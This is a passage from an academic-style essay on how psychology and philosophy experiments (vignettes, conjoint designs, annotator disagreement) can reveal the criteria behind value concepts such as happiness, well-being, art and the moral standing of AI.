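For well-being, the lack of suitable labels is a bigger obstacle than the correlation between criteria. The participants in these surveys described their own lives. If someone reports high satisfaction and frequent joy, researchers can't tell from that which of the two, if either, the person believes well-being consists in.

The closest thing to a label is a question asking people how happy they are without defining the word. Both Goodman and colleagues and Margolis and colleagues included one, so we can use their published correlations to regress happiness on the two criteria. In Goodman and colleagues' data, the standardised weights are about 0.72 for positive emotion and 0.20 for life satisfaction. In Margolis and colleagues' data, they are 0.54 and 0.35. Positive emotion has the larger weight in both, but by a factor of 3.6 in the first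 and only 1.5 in the second.

Small errors could change the second result considerably. The two weights would be equal if happiness had a correlation of 0.80 with both emotion and life satisfaction, instead of 0.82 and 0.78. A weakness of the first result is that the questions about positive emotion closely resemble the question about happiness. And since each participant labelled only one life, neither pair of numbers shows how much weight any individual gives each criterion when judging happiness. Happier people may simply have more positive emotion, whatever they think happiness is.

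### Robust or untested

If a concept's criteria correlate at 0.98, there may be a lasting causal link between them, which would make the concept robust. Or perhaps nobody has yet seen a case where one is met without the other, as with the heart stopping and the brain dying in 1900. A researcher can't tell which explanation is right from the correlation alone, and can't work out the tail dependence from it either.

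We can use the correlation between two criteria to estimate how often they diverge in ordinary life and so test the concept. If life satisfaction and positive emotion follow a joint normal distribution and correlate at 0.56, as in Joshanloo's data, about 31% of people would be above average on one and below average on the other. Only about one person in 200, or roughly 20 people in Joshanloo's sample, would be at least one standard deviation above average on one and at least one below on the other. At a correlation of 0.98, we would expect no such people, even in a sample of millions.

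A low correlation is therefore not clearly a bad sign. If cases often meet one criterion but not another, people have had the chance to notice and work out what they think. They may have settled on a rule, as a university does when it fixes the weights of exams and coursework, or they may still disagree. A researcher who ranked concepts by correlation alone wouldn't know whether to worry more about those with high correlations or those with low ones.

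The cases that matter most also barely change a correlation. Margolis and colleagues imagine a self-flagellating monk who is completely satisfied with a painful life. If we added one such monk to Goodman and colleagues' 517 participants, two standard deviations above average in satisfaction and two below in positive emotion, the correlation between the two would fall from 0.75 to 0.74. Goodman and colleagues also grouped participants with similar profiles and found low, medium and high scorers, but no group that was high on some components and low on others. This suggests that such people are uncommon in the sample, but it doesn't show how anyone would judge the monk.

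### Missing criteria, narrow samples and halo effects

If the researchers leave out a criterion, the regression may assign its weight to the included criteria that correlate with it. Suppose annotators weight life evaluation and positive emotion equally, at 0.5 each, and the two correlate at 0.75. If the researchers left out positive emotion, they would estimate a weight of 0.875 for life evaluation. Life evaluation alone would correlate with the labels at 0.94, so well-being would look very much like a concept with a single criterion.

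This is hard to rule out because there are so many possible criteria. Goodman and colleagues cite a review that found 196 components in 99 questionnaires, and note that there are 2,289,653,184 ways to choose five of them. Asking ordinary people helps only partly. When Margolis and colleagues asked participants to list the six most important things they wanted in life, they rarely mentioned spiritual goals, so the resulting measure of fulfilled desires probably misses spiritual well-being.

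Narrow samples can distort a correlation in either direction. If two criteria correlate at 0.75 in a whole population, they correlate at only about 0.56 among people with above-average life evaluation, because life evaluation varies much less within that group. A sample that leaves out people who score high on one criterion and low on the other will make the criteria look more closely linked than they are. Disabato and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence for a general factor comes from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

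Halo effects occur when a general impression influences every specific rating. Seligman suspects that they inflated the correlations in Goodman and colleagues' study, where each participant supplied all the scores. Margolis and colleagues measured a related bias, the tendency to give socially desirable answers. Controlling for it lowers the correlation between life satisfaction and emotion only slightly, from 0.79 to about 0.74, although the questionnaire wouldn't capture every kind of halo effect. Goodman and colleagues mention another study that used reports from people who knew the participants. It also found no evidence of distinct types of well-being.

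The risk may be greater with annotators. Someone who has decided that a described life is going well might rate its enjoyment as high even if the description barely mentions enjoyment. One remedy is to have some people score the criteria and others assign the label, so that one person's overall impression can't create a correlation between the scores and the label.

### Ratings of abstract words

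Ranking many concepts would require a list of criteria for each, but databases of word ratings offer a quick first look. In *Quantifying the Multidimensionality of Abstract Concepts*, Borsa, Arioli and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 964 Italian nouns from 542 people and analysed the 807 abstract ones. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly words related to eight dimensions, including the social, moral, economic and theoretical. No participant rated the same word on all eight, which should limit halo effects.

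From the average ratings they calculated an exclusivity score:

exclusivity = 100 × (highest rating − lowest rating) / (sum of the eight ratings)

A word with the same rating on every dimension scores 0. A word with a 7 on one dimension and a 1 on the other seven scores about 43. "Noun" scored highest, at 35.76, because it related strongly to the theoretical dimension and to little else. "Deprivation" scored lowest, at 5.52.

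About 91% of the words drew on more than one dimension. That figure is probably too high, since Borsa and colleagues counted any dimension with an average rating above 3.5, and the scale's neutral point was 4. The pattern is still relevant to value concepts, because moral words tended to draw on social life, mental states and inner experience as well, and 166 words combined all four. Economic, quantitative and theoretical words were more likely to have high exclusivity scores.

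A low score might be a reason to examine a concept early, since a word that relates to many dimensions may well have several criteria. But the dimensions are broad subject areas, and a rating of a word contains no information about how people judge cases. Participants can agree that "crime" is both a moral and a social word without considering whether a harmless breach of the law is a crime.

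## Constructed cases that separate the criteria

Ordinary samples contain hardly anyone like the self-flagellating monk, who is completely satisfied with a painful life. But a researcher can describe him in a vignette, a description a few sentences long, and ask a thousand people whether he is happy. Because the researcher chooses which criteria each vignette meets, they can separately vary criteria that nearly always occur together in life.

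### Factorial vignettes

In a factorial experiment, the researcher writes one vignette for each combination of the criteria. If the criteria of well-being are rating one's life highly and feeling good most days, there are four vignettes: the person meets both criteria, only the first, only the second, or neither. The rest of the description stays the same. Each participant reads one randomly chosen vignette and rates from 1 to 7 how much they agree that the person is happy. Because the assignment is random, differences between the groups' average ratings beyond chance must come from the vignettes rather than from who read them.

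Suppose the average ratings are 6 for the person who meets both criteria, 4.5 for life evaluation alone, 4 for positive emotion alone and 2.5 for neither. A criterion's main effect is the average difference it makes to the rating. High life evaluation raises the rating by 2 points whether or not the person feels good, so its main effect is 2. The main effect of positive emotion is 1.5. The criteria don't interact, meaning that the effect of one doesn't depend on the other.

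If people called someone happy only when they met both criteria, the ratings might instead be 6, 2.5, 2.5 and 2.5. High life evaluation would then add 3.5 points for someone who feels good and nothing for someone who doesn't. The difference between those two effects, 3.5, is the interaction.

This design removes the problem that high correlations cause in labelled data. If equal numbers of participants read each vignette, the criteria are uncorrelated in the experiment, however strongly they correlate in the world. Researchers also get verdicts about somebody else's life, which surveys of people's own lives don't provide.

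### The criterion-or-cue test

Vignettes can also help distinguish a criterion from a cue. A cue should lose its influence on people's verdicts once they know whether the criterion is met. If a concept has several criteria, each should still have its own effect on the verdict when people know whether the others are met.

Griffiths, Machery and Linquist (2008), in *The Vernacular Concept of Innateness*, applied this reasoning to the idea that a trait is inborn. They suspected that people call a trait innate when it seems to come from an animal's inner nature. People do seem to think about animals this way. Adults who imagine a cow raised by pigs expect it to moo, as Samuels (2016) recounts in *The Concept of Innateness as an Object of Empirical Enquiry*.

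Griffiths and colleagues predicted that fixity, typicality and function would each make a trait seem more innate. A trait is fixed if it develops the same way whatever the environment, typical if all normal members of the species have it, and functional if it benefits the animal.

Participants read about research on birdsong and then read a vignette about a real species, such as the Alder Flycatcher. Each vignette stated whether a male's adult song depends on the songs he heard when young, whether all males sing the same song, and whether the song attracts mates and defends territory or has no function, like the human appendix. Combining these three features in every possible way gave eight vignettes. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that the song was innate.

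Samuels describes three studies of this kind. In two of them each participant read a single version, and in the third the same people judged several. In all three, fixity and typicality made the song seem more innate, and fixity explained more of the variation in ratings than typicality did. The two features had additive effects, so the effect of one did not depend on the other. Function explained very little of the variation in any of the studies, and had no significant effect in the two where each participant read a single version.

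Fixity and typicality therefore pass the test, since each affected people who already knew about the other. Function doesn't clearly pass.

But a cue can also pass if the vignettes leave out the criterion it points to. Two unrelated symptoms of a disease will both raise a doctor's confidence in the diagnosis, but neither matters once a blood test confirms or rules out the disease. On Griffiths and colleagues' own account, people treat fixity and typicality as signs of an inner nature, so both may be symptoms of this kind. The vignettes didn't include whether the song came from the bird's inner nature, so the experiment can't show whether fixity counts in itself.

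Griffiths and colleagues also think the concept of innateness leads scientists into bad inferences. Someone might call a trait innate because it is typical of the species, then conclude without evidence that it has a function. Samuels objects that the experiments measured only the first step, from the feature to the word. Geologists also judge whether something is a mineral by several separable features, and nobody proposes to give up the concept of a mineral. Researchers could test the second step, from the word to other features, by telling people that a song is innate and asking what else they expect to be true of it. For well-being, they could tell people that somebody is happy and ask where that person stands on the ladder.

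### Art without an artist

*What Is Art?* (Mikalonytė and Kneer, 2023) used the same design with 888 participants. In the vignettes about painting, a person either decides to paint a picture or accidentally brushes against some jars, which spill onto an empty canvas. The result is either beautiful or boring, and critics and museums either celebrate it or ignore it. Other participants read similar vignettes about music. Everyone rated how far they agreed that the object was art and that an artist had made it.

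The table gives the effects as differences between averages, measured in standard deviations.

| Concept | Feature | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Art | Intention | 0.79 |
| Art | Beauty | 0.78 |
| Art | Recognition | 0.26 |
| Made by an artist | Intention | 1.26 |
| Made by an artist | Beauty | 0.39 |
| Made by an artist | Recognition | 0.17 |

The average rating for "art" was above the midpoint of the scale except when the object was neither beautiful nor made intentionally. A beautiful accident counted as art, and so did a boring picture that someone had meant to paint. Mikalonytė and Kneer conclude that none of the features is necessary and that art may be a cluster concept. The average rating for "artist", however, was above the midpoint only when the person had acted intentionally. The two words nearly always apply together in ordinary life, so it took a constructed case, a spilled jar of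 paint, to show that people apply them on different grounds.

These effects reflect both how much weight people give each criterion and how large a difference the vignettes describe. The beautiful object "evokes awe and wonder", while the other leaves viewers bored. A milder contrast would presumably have given beauty a smaller effect.

The claim that no feature is necessary also rests on averages. If 60% of participants rated the beautiful accident 7, and 40% rated it 1 because they think all art needs an artist, the average would be 4.6. That is above the midpoint, even though those 40% would consider intention strictly necessary.

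### Feeling good while leading a bad life

In *True Happiness* (2017), Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues asked whether moral goodness is a criterion of happiness. In one vignette, Sarah, a nurse in a children's hospital, feels good almost every day, is rarely sad or lonely, and is highly satisfied with her life. Some participants read that she gives the children vitamins, and others read that she poisons them with pesticide. She meets the two criteria of the running example in both versions, so any difference in ratings of her happiness suggests that something else affects the judgment.

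Across this and two similar stories, participants who saw both versions rated the good person's happiness 6.48 out of 7 on average and the bad person's 5.63. Happiness researchers showed the same effect, even though the usual scientific definition of happiness counts only feelings and satisfaction. In another experiment, some participants rated whether the person "feels good" instead of whether the person "is happy". Their ratings of the good and bad people barely differed (6.60 versus 6.57), so they apparently accepted that the bad people felt good.

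Phillips and colleagues tested whether moral badness lowers happiness ratings only because people dislike saying anything nice about someone bad, such as a poisoner. They showed some participants a short lecture on research linking happiness to selfishness and poor health, and others a lecture in praise of happiness. The first group then valued happiness less, but moral badness lowered happiness ratings by about the same amount in both groups.

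Their last experiment distinguishes criteria from cues better than the one on birdsong, because only some participants were told that the suspected criteria were met. The 400 participants read about either morally good or bad lives, or lives fortunate or unfortunate in other ways, such as being very rich or very poor. Half of the vignettes didn't mention the person's feelings. The other half stated that the person felt good and was satisfied with life.

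| Lives compared | Feelings not mentioned | Person feels good and is satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Morally good and bad | 4.65 and 2.20 (gap 2.45) | 6.29 and 4.93 (gap 1.36) |
| Fortunate and unfortunate | 5.76 and 2.57 (gap 3.19) | 6.49 and 6.20 (gap 0.29) |

Wealth, a comfortable job and an exciting place to live behaved like cues. They had a large effect when participants had to guess how the person felt, but about nine-tenths of that effect vanished when participants knew this. More than half of the effect of morality remained, as we would expect if morality is a criterion.

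In a further experiment, participants rated a violent white supremacist as happier than a shallow person who lies and uses others to get ahead (5.74 against 5.23), so the relevant value can't be simple moral goodness. Phillips and colleagues suggest that it may be something like having a meaningful life. If so, the vignettes varied two things at once, since a life of fanatical devotion is morally worse than a life of petty lying but may also seem to have more purpose.

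They also suggest that happiness may be a dual character concept, which has one set of descriptive criteria and another concerning a deeper value. Their example is a physics professor who runs experiments and develops theories but has no interest in the truth. People tend to say that the professor is clearly a scientist in one sense but, in a deeper sense, not truly a scientist. Somebody who gives the criteria of a cluster concept equal weight might rate such a case 4 out of 7, whereas with a dual character concept the same person might answer 7 to one question and 1 to another. An annotator who can give only one label has to choose a sense, and annotators may choose differently. Asking separately whether someone is happy and whether they are *truly* happy would help to reveal the two senses.

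### A minority behind the average

Kneer and Haybron (2023), in *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness*, reanalyzed Phillips and colleagues' first experiment by comparing each participant's ratings instead of the averages. Among participants who had judged both versions, 67% gave the good and the bad person the same rating. The average gap of 0.85 points therefore came entirely from the other third, whose ratings must have differed by about 2.6 points on average.

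The proportion also varied by story. About 80% rated the two nurses equally, compared with about 60% for a school janitor who either helps students or steals from them, and 50% for an uncle who either reads to his niece or abuses her. Many of those who rated the bad uncle or janitor as less happy wrote that the uncle was sick or deluded, or that the janitor was stealing to buy alcohol. They may have taken immorality as a sign of a troubled mind, despite what the vignette stated.

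Kneer and Haybron therefore wrote new vignettes about wrongs that the surrounding society accepted. One compares a cheerful slaveholder in the American South of the early 1800s with an equally cheerful doctor. About four in five of the 164 participants rated the good and bad characters equally happy. When asked directly, about the same proportion said that by "happy" they mean only a positive state of mind. The average difference in ratings was still statistically significant, at 0.35 standard deviations, and again came from a minority of participants.

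In *The Folk Concept of the Good Life* (2023), Kneer and Haybron report that bad character strongly lowered most people's judgments of whether someone has a good life but did not affect their judgments of happiness. Philosophers usually use "well-being" for a third concept, which Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues describe in *The Folk Theory of Well-Being* as a life that is good for the person who lives it. A developer who asked annotators about "happiness" could therefore get quite different labels from one who asked about "a good life" in cases like the slaveholder's.

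### How different people produce the same averages

The averaging problem can be worse than a minority effect. Suppose participants rate the four well-being vignettes from the start of this section, and each judges in one of five ways.

| How the person judges | Both high | Only life evaluation high | Only positive emotion high | Neither high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the two criteria | 7 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
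| Uses only life evaluation | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses only positive emotion | 7 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Requires both | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Accepts either | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 |

In one population, everyone weighs life evaluation and positive emotion equally and adds them. The averages are 7, 4, 4 and 1, so each criterion has a main effect of 3 and there is no interaction. In a second population, half the people use only life evaluation and half use only positive emotion, but the averages are the same. As with a pooled regression, a reader who saw only these averages could wrongly conclude that everyone in the second population weighs the criteria equally and adds them.

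The spread of the ratings would distinguish the first two populations, because everyone in the first gives a split case a 4, while the second is divided between 7s and 1s. In a third population, half the people require both criteria and half accept either. Its average ratings match those of the other two, and its spread matches the second's. If each participant judges only one vignette, no analysis of the ratings can tell the second population from the third.

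The second and third populations differ in how the same person judges the two split cases. In the second, everyone who calls the satisfied but joyless Finn happy denies that the joyful but dissatisfied Indonesian is happy, and vice versa. In the third, each person gives the same answer for both. This matters when deciding what an AI system should promote. If the system can raise only one criterion, half of the second population will think it chose the wrong one. In the third population, nobody cares which criterion it raises, and people disagree only about whether one is enough.

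The remedy is again to estimate each participant's weights separately. This requires each participant to judge several vignettes, with more than one of each kind because real answers contain noise.

Showing people several versions can change how they judge. Samuels describes an experiment about a baby with a rare genetic condition, whose mother's milk will give it either extraordinary mathematical abilities or serious disabilities. Participants who each read only one version rated the abilities as more innate than the disabilities, at 4.56 against 3.90. When other participants saw both versions, with the differing words underlined, the ratings were closer, at 4.62 and 4.33. The experiment was part of an online study with 6,549 participants in total, so chance is an unlikely explanation. People may have noticed that they were treating a good and a bad outcome differently and corrected themselves.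 In the happiness experiment, the gap was 0.90 when people read one version and 0.85 when they read both, so reflection seems to weaken that effect much less.

### Conjoint experiments on moral standing

Moral standing, meaning whether something matters morally for its own sake, may have many more than three criteria. Conjoint experiments can handle longer lists. In each round, participants choose between two new descriptions whose features the researchers have set at random.

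*Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,163 participants in the United States. Each participant chose 13 times which of two "artificial beings" it would be more morally wrong to harm. The beings were described using 11 features, and each participant saw seven of them.

The main result for each feature is its average marginal component effect, which is how much more often participants chose a being with one level of the feature than with another, averaged over the other features in the descriptions and over all participants.

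| Feature | Comparison | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | To a great extent / not at all | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | To a great extent / not at all | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | To a great extent / not at all | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | To a great extent / not at all | 17.6 |
| Body | Human-like / none | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | To a great extent / not at all | 12.2 |
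| Purpose | Companionship / entertainment | 11.5 |
| Uses human language | To a great extent / not at all | 11.3 |
| Acts autonomously | To a great extent / not at all | 10.6 |
| Has a complex program | To a great extent / not at all | 9.1 |
| Intelligence | To a great extent / somewhat | 8.4 |

All 11 effects were statistically significant. The figure for intelligence isn't comparable with the rest, because every being had at least some intelligence. Ladak and colleagues were surprised that four of the five largest effects concern how well the AI would get on with people, since earlier research had emphasised the capacity to feel. They suggest that people see AIs as threatening and grant moral consideration only to those that seem well-intentioned. If so, a hostile AI that suffers would be a difficult split case, since many people would still think its suffering gives it moral standing.

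However, the experiment can't show which features are criteria. Ladak and colleagues described only behaviour, because some participants would not have believed that an AI could feel anything. Emotional expression might therefore matter in itself, or only as a sign of real feeling. The approach Phillips and colleagues took with happiness would help. Some descriptions could state that the being feels pain, and others that it doesn't. If emotional expression then had almost no effect, it would look like a cue rather than a criterion.

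The averages also don't show how many people care about each feature. The 23.7-point effect of moral judgment could arise because the feature influences everyone somewhat, or because about 30% of participants always choose the being that scores higher on it and the rest ignore it. Given how Ladak and colleagues drew the levels, someone who judged only by this feature would choose a being at the top level 90% of the time and one at the bottom level 10% of the time, so 30% of participants judging this way would be enough to turn that 80-point difference into the whole effect. Thirteen choices per person are too few to estimate each participant's weights on seven features with any confidence.

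A forced choice also produces an answer from people who think it is never wrong to harm an AI. The effects measure which AIs people would rather spare, and participants can strongly prefer to spare some AIs without believing that any AI has moral standing.

### The number of combinations

A full factorial design needs 2^*k* vignettes for *k* criteria that can each be present or absent. Two criteria need four vignettes, and the fourteen components of well-being that Longo, Coyne and Joseph settled on would need 16,384. The features in Ladak and colleagues' experiment allow 157,464 complete descriptions. Their participants judged 30,238 descriptions, each with four features missing.

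If a researcher assigns *N* participants evenly across conditions, the standard error of a main effect is 2/√*N* standard deviations, however many other features vary at the same time. An interaction between two criteria is a difference between differences, and its standard error is 4/√*N*. Detecting it as reliably as a main effect of the same size takes four times as many participants, and detecting an interaction among three criteria takes sixteen times as many.

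In a birdsong experiment with 240 participants, 30 for each vignette, the standard error of an interaction would be 4/√240, or about 0.26 standard deviations. If fixity raised ratings by 1.2 standard deviations when all males sang the same song, but by only 0.6 when their songs varied, that large interaction would still fail to reach significance about one time in three. A nonsignificant interaction is therefore rather weak evidence that people simply add the features up.

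Judgments about unusual cases also depend most on interactions. A concept might look additive in every combination that people commonly meet and still have a threshold, such as a level of misery beyond which no amount of life satisfaction makes someone happy. Eleven features form 55 pairs and 165 triples that could interact. Nobody is likely to run experiments large enough to check them all, so researchers have to decide in advance which ones seem likely to cause problems.

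### Cases that people won't accept

A vignette separates the criteria only if participants believe it. In Phillips and colleagues' first experiment, 279 people read both versions of a story, and 95 failed at least one question about whether the characters felt good, rarely felt bad and were satisfied with life. Phillips and colleagues excluded those people, which makes sense if the aim is to study judgments about characters who feel good. But some of them may have understood the text and refused to believe it. The experiment doesn't show how they would judge cheerful people who poison children if a new technology made such people common.

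The best-known split case for well-being has a similar problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, and asked whether they would plug in. Someone inside would feel wonderful and, believing the experiences were real, would probably rate their life near the top of the ladder. They would meet both criteria and lack only contact with reality. Most people say they wouldn't plug in. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, philosophers have widely treated this as a decisive argument against the view that well-being consists only in mental states, and one incomplete count found twenty-eight scholars who wrote that the argument succeeds.

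People may refuse to enter the experience machine because of status quo bias, a preference for things as they are. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013) argues that this bias distorts people's answers to both the original scenario and the alternative versions that critics had proposed, so it uses a series of experiments to develop a fairer version.

A factorial version could vary the starting point along with the machine. Some participants would imagine living in the real world and deciding whether to enter the machine, while others would imagine learning that they had always been in the machine and could now leave. If people valued only contact with reality, both groups should choose the real world equally often, but if they only preferred what they were used to, both groups would stay where they were.

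Even then, the question would be about what people choose. Someone might refuse the machine because their children need them, while thinking that life inside would be very good for the person living it. Asking participants to judge how well a stranger's life in the machine is going would be closer to the judgment an annotator makes.

### From invented cases to future ones

Small changes in wording can change the weights. In a later version of the birdsong experiment, the researchers replaced "innate" with "in its DNA". Samuels reports that fixity, typicality and function then explained 46% of the variance instead of 16%. Function, which had barely mattered for "innate", became a better predictor than typicality. The researchers hoped the new phrase would capture the same concept more effectively, but Samuels suspects it introduced a different one, perhaps because people associate DNA with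 natural selection. It's hard to say which weights are right without an independent way to tell when two phrases express the same concept.

Changing the subject of the vignette can matter just as much. In *Innateness is for animals*, Nettle asked 200 British adults to imagine noticing that a person or an animal had some ability, such as being good at finding wild fruit. Most called the ability innate if it belonged to an animal, but most did not if it belonged to a human. The odds of an "innate" answer were about five times higher for animals. So an experiment using vignettes about birds would have been a poor guide to how people apply the word to humans, even for the same abilities. Similarly, weights estimated from vignettes about human well-being might not apply to animals or AI systems.

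Researchers can also vary only the features they have thought of. Ladak and colleagues began with 24 features from earlier research, asked people to rate their importance and suggest others, and kept 11. But vignettes also have features their writers never meant to test. The story about the janitor was supposed to be about theft, but many participants reacted to the drinking. An AI system that pursued one criterion of well-being without regard to the rest would produce lives with many such details, and nobody would have chosen those details to make the comparison fair.

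## What disagreement among people reveals

Annotation projects often have several people label the same case, so their records show where people disagree. Researchers usually measure agreement to check the quality of their labels. These records could also help identify fragile concepts, but a low agreement score can reflect tired annotators or bad instructions as easily as a disputed concept.

### How agreement is scored

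Suppose two annotators judge whether each of 100 people is happy, and give different labels to 10 of them. Their raw agreement is 90%. As James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus*, raw agreement can make labels look more reliable than they are, because two annotators who call nearly everyone happy will often agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same labels were shuffled at random among the cases. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and it can count ratings that are close together on a scale as smaller disagreements.

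The correction depends heavily on how common each label is. If half of the labels in the example are "happy", alpha is 0.80. If 90% are, it drops to 0.45, and at 95% it is −0.05, although the annotators still agree about 90 of the 100 people. Something similar may have happened in *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), a dataset of Reddit comments that annotators labelled for toxic implications. Annotators of the Dutch comments chose "negative" rather than "neutral" or "positive" for 88% of their labels on one question about the implications, yet Fleiss's kappa, a close relative of alpha, was −0.05 for that question.

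Alpha is even less suitable for split cases. Suppose many annotators judge 50 people who all rate their lives highly and rarely feel good, and 95% of the annotators call each of them happy. Two annotators will disagree 9.5% of the time. Because the cases are all alike, the disagreement expected after shuffling the labels is also 9.5%, so alpha is about 0. Alpha would also be about 0 if the annotators had split evenly over every case. A researcher looking for fragile concepts needs to distinguish these two results, so raw disagreement is the better starting point, provided there is a baseline to compare it with.

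James also stresses that high agreement shows only that annotators apply a scheme consistently. If the instructions were to call anyone on step 7 of the ladder or above happy, annotators would agree almost perfectly, but their agreement would show nothing about their concept of happiness.

### Why annotators disagree

Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, discuss why annotators disagree about whether one sentence follows from another. They trace the disagreements to ambiguous sentences, unclear instructions and the annotators' own behaviour, and note that there is no established method for telling these causes apart.

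For value concepts, we need to divide the sources of disagreement slightly more finely. Two annotators may disagree about whether the satisfied but joyless Finn is happy because one of them clicked without reading, or because the instructions left open whether "happy" refers to this week or to a whole life. They may disagree about the facts, if one believes that joyless people who report satisfaction are usually hiding depression. Both may find the case borderline and answer almost at random. Or they may have different concepts of happiness, with one giving more weight to life evaluation and the other to positive emotion. An agreement score does not distinguish these cases, but only the last is between-person variation in judgment weights.

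The labels that annotators confuse can help explain why they disagree. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), annotators labelled the sentiment of political texts in Setswana, and the labels they confused most often were always "negative" and "neutral". This makes sense because political criticism in Setswana is often indirect. In later batches, agreement fell because annotators confused every pair of labels more often, which suggests that they had become careless. However, James notes that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments, which may instead inflate agreement.

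Borderline cases produce disagreement even between one person's own judgments. *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), a study of images graded for visibility, reports that an annotator who relabelled 232 images after three months changed the label on 54% of them. Most of the changes were small, and among the images that received a visibility grade both times, 94% moved by one grade or not at all.

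### Split cases minus ordinary cases

Carelessness and unclear instructions should affect ordinary cases about as much as split cases. So one simple way to isolate the effect of separating the criteria is to subtract:

excess disagreement = disagreement on split cases − disagreement on matched ordinary cases

Disagreement here means the chance that two randomly chosen annotators give different verdicts. If a share *p* of annotators says "happy", that chance is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%.

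The four vignettes from the factorial design are well matched. In the ordinary ones, a person meets both criteria or neither. The split ones recombine the same sentences, so a badly worded sentence about enjoyment appears equally often on both sides of the subtraction. The same annotators should judge all four under the same instructions.

The figures in this table are invented.

| Concept | Disagreement on ordinary cases | Disagreement on split cases | Excess disagreement |
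|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being | 10% | 42% | 32 points |
| Offensiveness | 34% | 40% | 6 points |
| Goal in football | 3% | 4% | 1 point |

If 95% of the cases in a dataset were ordinary, annotators would disagree about 12% of the time on well-being and 34% on offensiveness. A researcher who looked only at those totals would worry about offensiveness and probably leave well-being alone. The subtraction reverses the order. (Disagreement on ordinary cases is still worth investigating, since it might come from a criterion that nobody thought to list.)

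Random errors also shrink the difference. If each answer has a probability *c* of being a coin toss, then both annotators are paying attention with probability (1 − *c*)², and otherwise they disagree half the time. The half-the-time part cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

measured excess = (1 − *c*)² × true excess

If 10% of judgments are coin tosses, the 32 points for well-being fall to 26, and if 30% are, they fall to 16. Comparing a carefully labelled concept with a carelessly labelled one would therefore be unfair without a correction for *c*.

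Sampling error is a problem too. If 100 people judge one split vignette and another 100 judge one ordinary vignette, the margin of error on the 32 points is about 11 points either way. Samples of this size are large enough to show that well-being has some excess disagreement, but too small to distinguish offensiveness from the football goal.

The subtraction leaves some disagreement that has nothing to do with how people weight the criteria. Annotators may find a split case harder to believe than an ordinary one, and so make different assumptions about the facts. Asking them afterwards whether they think the Finn is really satisfied would catch some of this. Anyone who gives both criteria similar weight will also find many split cases borderline, so even people with identical concepts could disagree more about them. To distinguish that from a difference in concepts, researchers would have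 to ask the same people more than once.

### Counting versions of a concept

*Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) is the most ambitious attempt to do this. It surveyed 1,799 people in the United States, half about animals and half about politicians. Each participant in the animal half had one target, such as a penguin, and saw 36 pairs of other animals. For each pair, they chose the animal more similar to the target and guessed how many people out of 100 would agree. Some of these questions are split cases of a sort, such as whether a penguin is more similar to a chicken, which is also a bird, or a whale, which also swims. The politician half worked the same way, and every question appeared twice.

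When participants answered the same questions twice, they gave the same answer on 88% of them. Average agreement between different people was 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% depending on the concept.

The repeated questions show how much of the disagreement could be noise. If everyone had the same concept of a penguin and differed only through random slips, two people would agree with each other as often as one person agreed with their own earlier answer, which was 88% of the time. They agreed much less often, so random slips can't explain all of the disagreement.

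The 50% figure is puzzling, though. On a question with two options, randomly chosen pairs of people agree at least half the time on average, however opinion is split. The 33% average for one concept therefore can't be raw agreement, and Marti and colleagues may have used some other score. Their main estimates come from the answers themselves and don't depend on the 50% figure.

Marti and colleagues estimated how many versions of each concept people had, using a clustering model called a Chinese restaurant process. In this model, people enter a restaurant one at a time, and each table represents one version of the concept. Each person joins an occupied table with a probability proportional to the number of people already there, or starts a new one. The hundredth person starts a new table with probability 1/100, which makes a few large tables more likely than many small ones. The model combines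 this seating rule with how well the answers of people at the same table match. It assumes that two answers from the same table agree 88% of the time, the rate at which people agreed with themselves. It therefore tends to add a table only when people differ by more than their own inconsistency would explain.

With 100 people per concept, Marti and colleagues estimated that there were 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 versions of each politician concept. They found similar ranges when they instead assumed at the start that every possible seating was equally likely. The lowest animal estimates therefore probably don't just reflect the original seating rule, which by itself produces about five tables, or versions, for 100 people.

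Other versions may exist that nobody in the sample had. Ecologists face the same problem when they count species, and Marti and colleagues borrowed one of their estimators. In its basic form, it is

estimated total = *S* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

where *S* is the number of versions in the sample, *n* is the number of people, *f*₁ is the number of versions that only one person had, and *f*₂ is the number that exactly two people had. Many versions with a single holder suggest that a larger sample would turn up more. In an invented sample of 100 people with 10 versions, four of them held by one person and two held by two, the estimate is about 14. Using a refined form of this estimator, Marti and colleagues put the number of versions in the population at between 6 and 50, depending on the concept.

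The number of versions matters because people were often split among them. The chance that two random people shared a version was only 14–70% for animals and 13–33% for politicians. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, gave similar results, with 6 to 11 versions for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Most participants agreed that seals are slippery and not feathered, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

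Participants were also mostly unaware of the variation. They tended to expect about two-thirds of people to agree with them, even on answers that almost nobody else gave. Scott Alexander had suspected that people use the word "happy" differently without realizing it.

Two people can disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale and still pick out exactly the same birds as penguins, so these numbers are not counts of fragile concepts. To apply the method to well-being, researchers could ask people which of two described lives is happier, ask again later, and cluster the answers. They would then need to check how far apart the clusters are, because a dozen versions of the concept that give the criteria nearly the same weights would cause less trouble than two that follow different criteria.

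### Groups, mistakes and compatible answers

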